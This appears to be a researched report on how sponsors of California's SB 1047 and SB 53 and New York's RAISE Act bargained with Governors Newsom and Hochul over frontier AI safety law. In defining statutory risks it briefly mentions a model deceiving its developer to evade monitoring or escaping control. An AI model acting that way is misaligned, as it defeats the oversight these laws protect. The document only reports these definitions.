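# How the sponsors of state AI safety bills bargained with Governors Newsom and Hochul

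## The bills, the people and the rules for signing a law in each state

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York passed three bills to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Congress had no such law, so the two states set what Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) called de facto safety rules for the country. The bills' sponsors, the legislators who introduced them, steered them through and negotiated their text, were all Democrats, as were both governors. But California's governor vetoed the first bill and signed a much narrower one a year later. New York's governor waited six months to act on the third, and signed it only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. The sponsors called the New York result a victory, while other observers called it a retreat. They disagree about leverage, meaning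 a sponsor's ability to get a governor to accept terms the governor would not have chosen alone.

### Three bills and five politicians

Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have required safety tests of models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). It would also have let the state attorney general hold developers liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how they were used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

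SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace its text with one modeled on SB 53, and the replacement left out the ban.

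Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored both California bills, so he had to negotiate SB 53 with Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics, which published its final report in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an effort to carry out the group's recommendations.

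In New York, Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and negotiated the compromise with Hochul, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A 2024 analysis cited by the Rockland County Business Journal found that Hochul amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate.

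### What the statutes regulate

Computers train a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Legislators use it, sometimes together with cost, as a rough proxy for how capable a model is likely to be, because the developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the finished model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed in June, used the same number of operations but paired it with a computing cost of more than $100 million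 and had no revenue test.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and handling catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework" and New York's June text called it a "safety and security protocol". "Catastrophic" has a numerical meaning in SB 53: a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. The model must do this in one of a few ways:

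- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state. Two involve death or bodily injury, either because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. California gives developers 15 days to report. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the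 RAISE Act, copies the four definitions almost word for word but gives developers 72 hours.

### California: a fixed text and a deadline

A California governor receives a finished bill and can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The governor cannot edit it, except to reduce or strike out spending items. Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, which appears in full in Justia's *California Constitution*, normally gives the governor 12 days to act after receiving a bill. The governor has longer when a bill arrives at the end of a session, as both of Wiener's bills did.

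In an even-numbered year, the governor has until 30 September to act on bills that the legislature passed before 1 September and that still await the governor's decision after that date. In an odd-numbered year, the governor has 30 days from the start of the legislature's recess. If the governor does not act by the deadline, the bill becomes law.

A vetoed bill returns to the house where it began, with the governor's objections. The legislature can override the veto by a vote of two-thirds of the full membership of each house. In the 40-member Senate that means 27 votes, the number printed beside the vetoed bills in the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024).

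Under these rules, a sponsor who wants to trade a concession for a signature has to put the concession into the bill before the final vote, and has to guess what the governor will accept unless the governor's staff will tell him. In an even-numbered year he has little chance to correct a wrong guess, because neither house may pass a bill from 1 September onward, apart from urgency measures, certain money bills and a few other exceptions. The constitution doesn't stop a governor from signing a bill and asking for a corrective one the next year, but no standing procedure links the two.

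SB 1047 was last amended on 22 August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and reached Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it three weeks later, one day before the deadline. The text could not be changed during those three weeks, so Wiener had little left to offer him. Newsom could still change his mind, and people could still lobby him to sign or veto the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

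The sponsors of SB 53 had more time to find out what Newsom would accept. He had promised at the time of the veto to keep working with the legislature, and the working group's report came out in June, well before the final Senate vote. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates that vote to 13 September 2025, and Newsom signed the bill sixteen days later.

### New York: a long wait and a second bill

On paper, New York's rules look much the same. The governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if the governor does neither. After the legislature's final adjournment, the governor has thirty days, and a bill left unsigned dies, which people in Albany call a pocket veto. An override takes two-thirds of the members elected to each house. These rules are in the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, the official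 text of Article IV, section 7 of the state constitution.

The difference is that the ten days begin when the bill reaches the governor, and in practice the governor chooses that day. Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed*, a guide from a group that follows state government, explains that the legislature passed 1,007 bills in 2022 and 839 in 2023, far too many to send over at once. By long-standing informal agreement, the governor "calls up" bills in batches. The governor takes the easy ones first and often leaves the most troubling ones until the last weeks of December, when there has been more time to decide and fewer reporters are watching.

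New York Senate rules require a bill to be delivered to the governor within 45 days unless its sponsor asks for it to be held, and sponsors typically ask to hold it until the governor is ready. If the sponsor withdraws the request, the Senate must send the bill within seven days. Since the RAISE Act reached the governor as a Senate bill, Gounardes could in principle have started Hochul's deadline for acting on it in the summer or fall. This might not have helped him, because a governor who has to decide early can veto the bill.

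PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, a bill tracker's record of the RAISE Act, shows that both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025 and that it went to Hochul 180 days later, on 9 December. She signed it on 19 December, one day before her deadline by a simple count of the days. If she had taken no action, the June text would have become law unchanged. But if she had requested the bill after 21 December, when by Albany custom the thirty-day limit applies, it would have failed unless she signed it.

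The long wait matters because New York governors have a third option besides simply signing or vetoing a bill. They can sign it in exchange for the legislature's agreement to pass a second bill changing the new law. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because New York numbers its new laws as chapters. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives a made-up example. The legislature passes a bill to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but does not want to be seen vetoing it, so she signs it, and in return the legislature sets the limit at $12,000 in the new year.

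The process runs like this:

1. The governor's office tells the legislature which changes it wants. The governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader and the bill's sponsors negotiate in private, usually through their staffs.
2. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill. With it she usually files an approval memorandum, a statement of why she signed that also records the agreed changes, though sometimes only in general terms.
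3. The legislature introduces the chapter amendment under a new bill number, and the public sees the exact wording for the first time. Both houses generally pass it between January and March.
4. The governor signs the second bill. Until then the original text is the law.

The agreement is informal, and as far as Reinvent Albany knows, no court would enforce it. The group also knows of no chapter amendment that the legislature failed to pass. A sponsor who broke a deal would presumably still need the same governor to sign their next bill.

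The second bill for the RAISE Act was S. 8828. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that it entered the Senate on 8 January 2026 and passed both houses by 11 March, and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March, so on paper the sponsors' version, including the ban, was in force for eight days. Under the replacement, the law takes effect in January 2027.

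It is hard to tell from the rules alone whether this system favors the governor or the sponsor. The governor negotiates in private after the legislature has voted, and can veto the bill. Legislators interviewed for City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021) said that the threat of a veto is present even when nobody voices it. "Sometimes you got to swallow it," State Senator Diane Savino said of one negotiated change. But Assembly Member Linda Rosenthal pointed out that vetoing a bill to protect vulnerable people looks bad, and legislators who suspect a bluff sometimes hold out. The changes also don't always weaken a bill. On one mortgage measure, Hochul asked for a shorter deadline than the legislature had set, and the sponsor happily agreed.

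### Chronology, and three possible answers

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces an expert group on AI rules |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; California's working group publishes its final report |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | President Donald Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
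| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act in return for a chapter amendment |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |
| October 2026 | Three states, now including Illinois, have frontier AI laws |
| December 2026 | SB 53 has been in force since January; the RAISE Act is weeks from taking effect |

The governors may have dictated terms. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the chapter amendment repeals the RAISE Act's entire original article and replaces it with a new one. If they did dictate terms, the final laws should contain little that the governors had not been willing to offer from the start.

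Another possibility is that the sponsors got the governors to accept stronger laws than they first offered. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the December talks with a text nearly identical to SB 53. The version she signed goes further in several places, including the 72-hour deadline. The case for this interpretation depends on how much those additions matter and whether Hochul was reluctant to concede them.

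Outside forces may also have moved both sides. Trump's order came eight days before Hochul signed and raised the prospect of preemption, in which federal action displaces state law. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the order as a warning to states that they would risk lawsuits if they regulated AI. Technology companies lobbied hard in both states, and by October 2026 Illinois had also passed a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). If these outside forces drove the governors' positions, those positions would have shifted however well or badly the sponsors negotiated. That would help explain why both governors asked in 2026 for tougher rules than the ones they had signed.

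## Newsom's case against SB 1047, and how Wiener came back with SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 that May, as Bustamante (2024) reports in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Before training a model above the bill's thresholds, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, put cybersecurity safeguards in place and build in a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a model above those thresholds.

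A first offense under SB 1047 could have brought a fine of up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing to train the model, and a repeat offense up to 30%, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for an 11 September 2025 hearing on the later bill. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

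### What Wiener conceded in August 2024

Wiener announced his main concessions on 15 August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, went through them one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The fund was one of three advocacy groups officially backing the bill.

Wiener's first big change was to drop the Frontier Model Division, which earlier drafts would have created inside state government. He gave its three main jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: adjusting the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. But he kept plans for a new Board of Frontier Models to oversee that work, and enlarged it from five members to nine. Newsom mentioned the board near the start of his veto message.

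Wiener also agreed to limit when the state could punish a developer. Under the amended text, the attorney general could seek civil penalties only for a violation that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its safety tests would have paid no fine if no harm or imminent threat resulted. The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop dangerous conduct before anyone was hurt, though Calvin acknowledged that such orders are hard to get.

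Several smaller changes also eased the bill's requirements. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, to prevent critical harm, instead of the "reasonable assurance" required in earlier drafts. False statements to the state would no longer have counted as perjury. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would have had no duties under the bill, a change meant to protect people who build on freely available models. Developers would have had to record their specific safety tests before releasing a model, rather than before training it.

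A few amendments made the bill stricter. The earlier text required developers to send their safety protocols and audit reports only to the new division. The amended bill would have required them to publish these documents, with sensitive passages redacted. It would also have made the state's rules for auditors binding and allowed fines for auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important.

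In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said that the amendments did not give everyone everything they had asked for but "addressed core concerns from industry leaders". Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against it than the stronger version had received in May.

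### Whether the governor's office negotiated

Wiener had made his concessions to people other than Newsom, who had the power to sign the bill. After the veto, Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he "would have welcomed this input" from Newsom's office during the legislative process, when there was still time to make changes.

He had an obvious interest in saying so, but other evidence fits his account. Calvin credited the August amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and did not mention the governor. When Newsom vetoed a bill that same weekend requiring human operators in driverless trucks, he pointed out that he had offered several amendments and that its backers had turned them down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major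 tech bills* (2024). He made no such claim in his message on SB 1047. None of this rules out private conversations between staff, but it suggests that Newsom never gave Wiener a list of terms.

Newsom's silence gave him an advantage, because a veto would have been much harder to explain if his office had named its terms and Wiener had met them.

Newsom discussed the bill publicly only after its text was final. On 17 September 2024, at the software company Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, he said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could profoundly damage the state's competitiveness, and that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable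 and which were hypothetical. He called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

In an interview at the conference, Newsom described standing backstage while two leading figures in AI argued over whether he should sign the bill. He presented himself as undecided, which may have been true.

### Newsom's three arguments, and Wiener's replies

Newsom made three main arguments in his veto message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024). The first was that a model's size is a poor proxy for its risk. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, while smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security".

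Wiener answered that Newsom was contradicting himself by complaining that "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". This doesn't quite meet the objection, because if a model's size is a poor proxy for its danger, a bill based on size can miss a dangerous small model and also burden a harmless large one.

The argument is much harder to reconcile with the bill Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and Wiener told the Assembly committee in September 2025 that its figure of 10^26 operations was consistent with SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature conceded Newsom's point in the law's opening findings, where it declared that models from smaller companies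 may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may be needed then.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the committee that SB 53 should apply based on the risk a model poses, not the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built highly capable models despite its small size. Newsom had made nearly the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024, but he still signed SB 53 in 2025.

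One possible defense of the change is that a crude threshold matters less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, because such a law does less damage when it covers the wrong companies. A second, weak defense is that SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 was more adaptable because it let a state agency change the computing threshold. Newsom probably objected less to where SB 1047 drew the line than to what it required of the companies above it. That would also fit his remarks at Dreamforce, where he talked mostly about keeping California's lead.

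Newsom's second argument was that the bill ignored how people use AI. Its requirements didn't depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", he wrote, if a large system performed them. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to cover only AI in those sensitive uses.

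Wiener didn't answer this separately in his statement, beyond the jibe about going too far, but his allies had two answers available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed on thezvi that the strict standards mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The other answer is that the bill was meant to prevent harms such as biological weapons attacks. A general-purpose model that can help someone build such a weapon can do so whatever its developer intended when releasing it, so a rule limited to hospitals, banks or courts would miss that danger.

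On this point too, SB 53, which Newsom later signed, does not do what he had asked for. It requires a developer to publish a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but the developer's duties don't depend on either. They even extend to models that the developer uses only internally.

Although Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, his third argument was that rules had to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, roughly a study of what they can do and how fast that is changing. He pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies, which were analyzing how AI could threaten California's critical infrastructure.

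Wiener called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He said that some of the field's leading minds had helped write it and that the two most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported it. His office also cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. These are the opinions of respectable authorities, but Newsom had asked for measurements.

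Newsom's demand for evidence raised the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led and the Assembly committee later quoted. Safeguards based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late for them to work. Newsom didn't say how much evidence would be enough, and left that question to a group of academics.

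Newsom also made commitments in the veto message that mattered later. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors had to be clear and enforceable. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on evidence.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom named the working group's three leaders in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked them for the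 kind of analysis he had said SB 1047 lacked.

Newsom's choice of Li was open to the objection that she was likely to agree with his veto. She had written in an op-ed that SB 1047 would harm American innovation, and her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Google welcomed the initiative and said it looked forward to working with it. Accountable Tech, a nonprofit critical of the industry, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

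Li was one of the final report's 23 authors, and the working group also took outside comments. In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would publish a draft, invite written responses and deliver a final report by the summer.

The draft, released in March 2025, urged lawmakers to plan for risks that nobody had yet observed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). That was closer to Wiener's position than to the line Newsom had drawn at Dreamforce between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. Wiener praised the draft and said it might influence his new bill, CalMatters reported. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* describes the draft more cautiously, as a possible "ceiling" on what Newsom would sign.

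Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published the final version on 17 June 2025. They endorsed no particular bill. Their general approach was "trust but verify", and four of their recommendations became the core of the argument for SB 53:

- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose the risks they find in their models and what they do about them. The authors compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more about their products' risks than anyone else does.
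- **Outside assessment.** Developers' own tests are not enough, and independent parties should evaluate the models too.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Existing laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts. But a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so lawmakers should consider protecting a wider range of reports.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers should have to report harmful events, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.

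"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" also addressed Newsom's first argument. It said that no single threshold would suit every purpose, and that lawmakers should be able to update both the number and what it measures. It warned against thresholds based on the size of the developer, because small companies can build influential and risky models. It also said that the case for concern about weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months since the draft.

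Newsom released the report himself and thanked its authors. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025), he contrasted it with a proposal in Congress to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. He was now publicly defending a state's right to regulate AI, and he used a report he had commissioned as his example of how to do it well.

### SB 53, version by version

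The bill Wiener introduced on 7 January 2025 was a single sentence declaring that the legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models. In that sentence, Wiener tied his bill to the governor's working group of experts, two months before the group released its draft. According to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), the safeguards might include the group's findings but would not be limited to them.

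The bill stayed small during the spring. Until July its subject line was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". It would have protected employees who reported dangers and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which had also been in SB 1047. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan.

Wiener rewrote the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. The new version would require developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and to tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the final report "perhaps gave the green light" for these additions. Before the final bargaining began, Wiener had already abandoned the most contested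 parts of SB 1047: the ban on releasing dangerous models, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the Board of Frontier Models.

The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by the Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then made the bill tougher. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a separate analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the changes. The committee added yearly audits by outside firms, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. Developers would have to say whether they could shut a model down, but the bill would not require that ability. They would have to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat. The committee also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare small startups.

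Most of the important cuts came in the weeks before the final vote, and they were in print by 5 September:

| | Wiener's text of 8 July | After the July hearing | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using more than 10^26 operations | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | Full duties above $500 million in revenue, lighter ones below |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
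| Maximum fine | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Published | Summaries go to the state in confidence |
| Updating the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |

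The definition of a critical safety incident also narrowed. In July, any unauthorized access to a model's weights would have counted, but in the final text it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The final list of what developers must publish also no longer includes whether a model can be shut down.

Some changes went against the companies. In July a risk had to threaten more than 100 people to count as catastrophic, and the final text lowered that number to 50. It also required companies below the revenue threshold, which the July committee had exempted, to publish basic information about their frontier models and report critical safety incidents.

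It is harder to establish who asked for which cuts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the cuts in September as a way "to address opposition concerns", which points to the companies and their trade associations. But the governor's staff took part this time. Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively on the bill with "stakeholders including the administration" before amending it. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the three advocacy groups backing SB 53, said the last amendments came out of negotiations with the administration and other interested parties. Neither said which side asked for any particular cut. The governor's office may have demanded the removal of the audits, or it may only have passed on or accepted a request from industry.

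Billen also said that the amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. That is a fair description of some amendments but not others. The final bill gives members of the public their own way to report incidents, and it extends some transparency to smaller developers. But it dropped the audits, which the committee's analysts noted had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. It also doesn't protect contractors, so outside experts whom a company hires to test its models can't count on the law if they speak up. And although the group had warned against using a developer's size as a threshold, the final bill raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

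The CalMatters transcript shows that little opposition to SB 53 remained by the hearing on 11 September. Four trade associations spoke briefly against the bill. The Chamber of Commerce's representative thanked Wiener for his work but opposed the bill unless he amended it further. When a Republican member asked why the large AI companies had taken no position, Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Anthropic, the exception, had sent a representative to support the bill. In its letter to the committee, the company praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

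The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day, 59 to 7, and the Senate gave final approval on 13 September, 29 to 8. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented it as the work of experts the governor had convened. The office also said that SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI, one of the issues that had made SB 1047 contentious.

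The bill reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it six days later. A year earlier he had warned that the wrong law could make California lose its lead in AI, but in his signing statement he described this one as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Delay, or a promise Newsom had to keep

On one reading, the working group gave Newsom a respectable way to delay and weaken regulation. In September 2024 he could have signed a bill requiring developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe. A year later he signed one that requires them to explain how they approach the problem. The Assembly committee called the new penalties "much more lenient". The largest fine is $1 million, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed $10 million for a first offense involving a $100 million model, and more for more expensive models.

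The strongest evidence for this reading is that Newsom signed a bill that used the same kind of threshold he had criticized and did no more to address how people use AI. If those were his real objections, a year of study did not resolve them, but the burden on companies did change. The experts' support did not protect measures that companies disliked, such as independent assessment. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and how far they were involved, but does not require it to use any.

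The opposite reading is that Newsom had created a standard that Wiener could hold him to. Newsom had written that safety protocols must be adopted, picked the experts, and released their report with his thanks, so he could hardly say that a bill based on it lacked evidence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which Wiener's allies matched the bill to the report section by section, quoting a recommendation and then the provision that carried it out. The legislature also referred to "the Governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy" in the law's findings.

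The order of events supports this reading too. Before the report, Wiener's bill covered only whistleblowers and a computing cluster, and the duties that make SB 53 a frontier AI law were all added afterward. The report also seems to have brought the governor's staff into negotiations. They helped shape the final text of SB 53, though by Wiener's account they had offered no input on SB 1047.

Still, the report endorsed no bill, and its warning about thresholds based on a company's size would have given Newsom a reason for a second veto. The Chamber of Commerce quoted that warning in its letter to the committee. Newsom signed anyway, which suggests that by September the bill required little enough of companies for him to accept it, however imperfectly it followed the report.

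The audit requirement is the best test of how far the report could constrain Newsom, because the experts had favored independent evaluation and a legislative committee had written it into the bill. The requirement was dropped during negotiations, even though it would not have taken effect for five years. The working group's report helped Wiener get disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection into law. It helped him much less in making those rules strict or in requiring outsiders to check that companies followed them.

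## Hochul's case for California's text, and the sponsors' case for the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before California's working group published its final report. PRIA's *New York S 6953* shows that the Senate Rules Committee approved it 20 to 0 and the full Senate 58 to 1. The bill's cosponsors included two Republican senators, Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello.

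Gounardes and Bores had already narrowed the bill by then. When Bores introduced it, he wrote in a memo that AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Lawmakers removed the third-party review and the whistleblower protections before the June vote, according to MultiState. Bores's office believed that state labor law already covered most or all of what the whistleblower section did. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists outside audits and whistleblower protections among the things Hochul's amendments removed, but PRIA's summary of the bill as passed contains neither, so those two cuts probably weren't Hochul's.

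### Six months of waiting

Over the summer, the sponsors publicly urged Hochul to sign the bill. In August, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. In a joint statement, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* (Gounardes, 2025), Gounardes and Bores said this proved that companies had never been telling the truth when they called such safeguards impossible to follow. That was a fair answer to the claim that the bill was unworkable, but a weaker one to companies that objected to a separate New York version of the rules, with fines of up to $30 million.

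The more important event of those months was Newsom's signing of SB 53 in California on 29 September. When New York's legislature voted in June, Wiener had not yet added the main safety rules to SB 53, so Hochul had no state frontier AI law to copy. After the signing, she had a finished alternative that a fellow Democrat had approved and most of the largest AI companies had not openly opposed. AI companies and startups urged New York to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

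Hochul left the bill until almost the end of the year. *consider calling the ny governor about the raise act*, a post by supporters on the forum LessWrong, counted 161 bills on her desk at midday on 9 December and only five that she had not yet requested, including the RAISE Act. The post suggested that she might be planning to sign the bill quietly over the holidays or using the deadline to negotiate it down to parity with SB 53, and the second guess turned out to be close.

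Hochul called up the bill on Monday 8 December, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Open States, which tracks legislative records, confirms that the legislature delivered it the next day. The gap may explain why some reporters gave her deadline as 19 December and others as 20 December.

On the same Monday, President Trump said he would act that week to stop states from regulating AI. Gounardes and Bores responded in the New York State Senate's *Trump’s Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (2025). They called the RAISE Act a set of commonsense guardrails and said that states like New York "must fight back". They wanted signing their bill to look like resistance to Trump, which would appeal to a Democratic governor. Hochul later presented the law that way, but only after replacing most of its text.

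### The redline

Hochul's office answered with a redline, a copy of the bill marked with the deletions and additions it wanted. A person familiar with the negotiations told Axios that Hochul sent it to the legislature on Tuesday 9 December. Lapowsky broke the story in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, an article for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Two people who had reviewed the redline told her that it replaced the whole RAISE Act with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes.

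The new text would have removed the ban on dangerous releases, assigned the main duties to companies based on their revenue instead of their computing costs, and capped fines at $1 million.

Every contemporary account of the redline's contents relies on unnamed sources. Axios also cited people who had reviewed the document, and they may have been the same sources. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, would not discuss the details. The central claim is still well supported, because nobody in the governor's office denied it, City & State later reported it as fact, and the law Hochul signed consists largely of SB 53's language.

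Axios's source said that the redline dropped a requirement to report security incidents. The source probably meant the RAISE Act's broader requirement, which covered incidents that raised the risk of serious harm even if no harm had yet followed. The redline can't have dropped all incident reporting, because SB 53 requires it and City & State describes Hochul's proposal as giving companies 15 days to report incidents.

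The claim that Hochul had issued an ultimatum also comes from unnamed people, and they plainly preferred the legislature's bill. "The message has been very clear: Take it or leave it," one told Lapowsky. Three people with knowledge of the talks gave Route Fifty a similar account, saying there had been little or no discussion of a compromise since the redline arrived. If the redline was Hochul's final offer, a veto looked likely, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law.

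### The case for a single text

Hochul's public explanations were short. On the day she signed the bill, she said it built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios.

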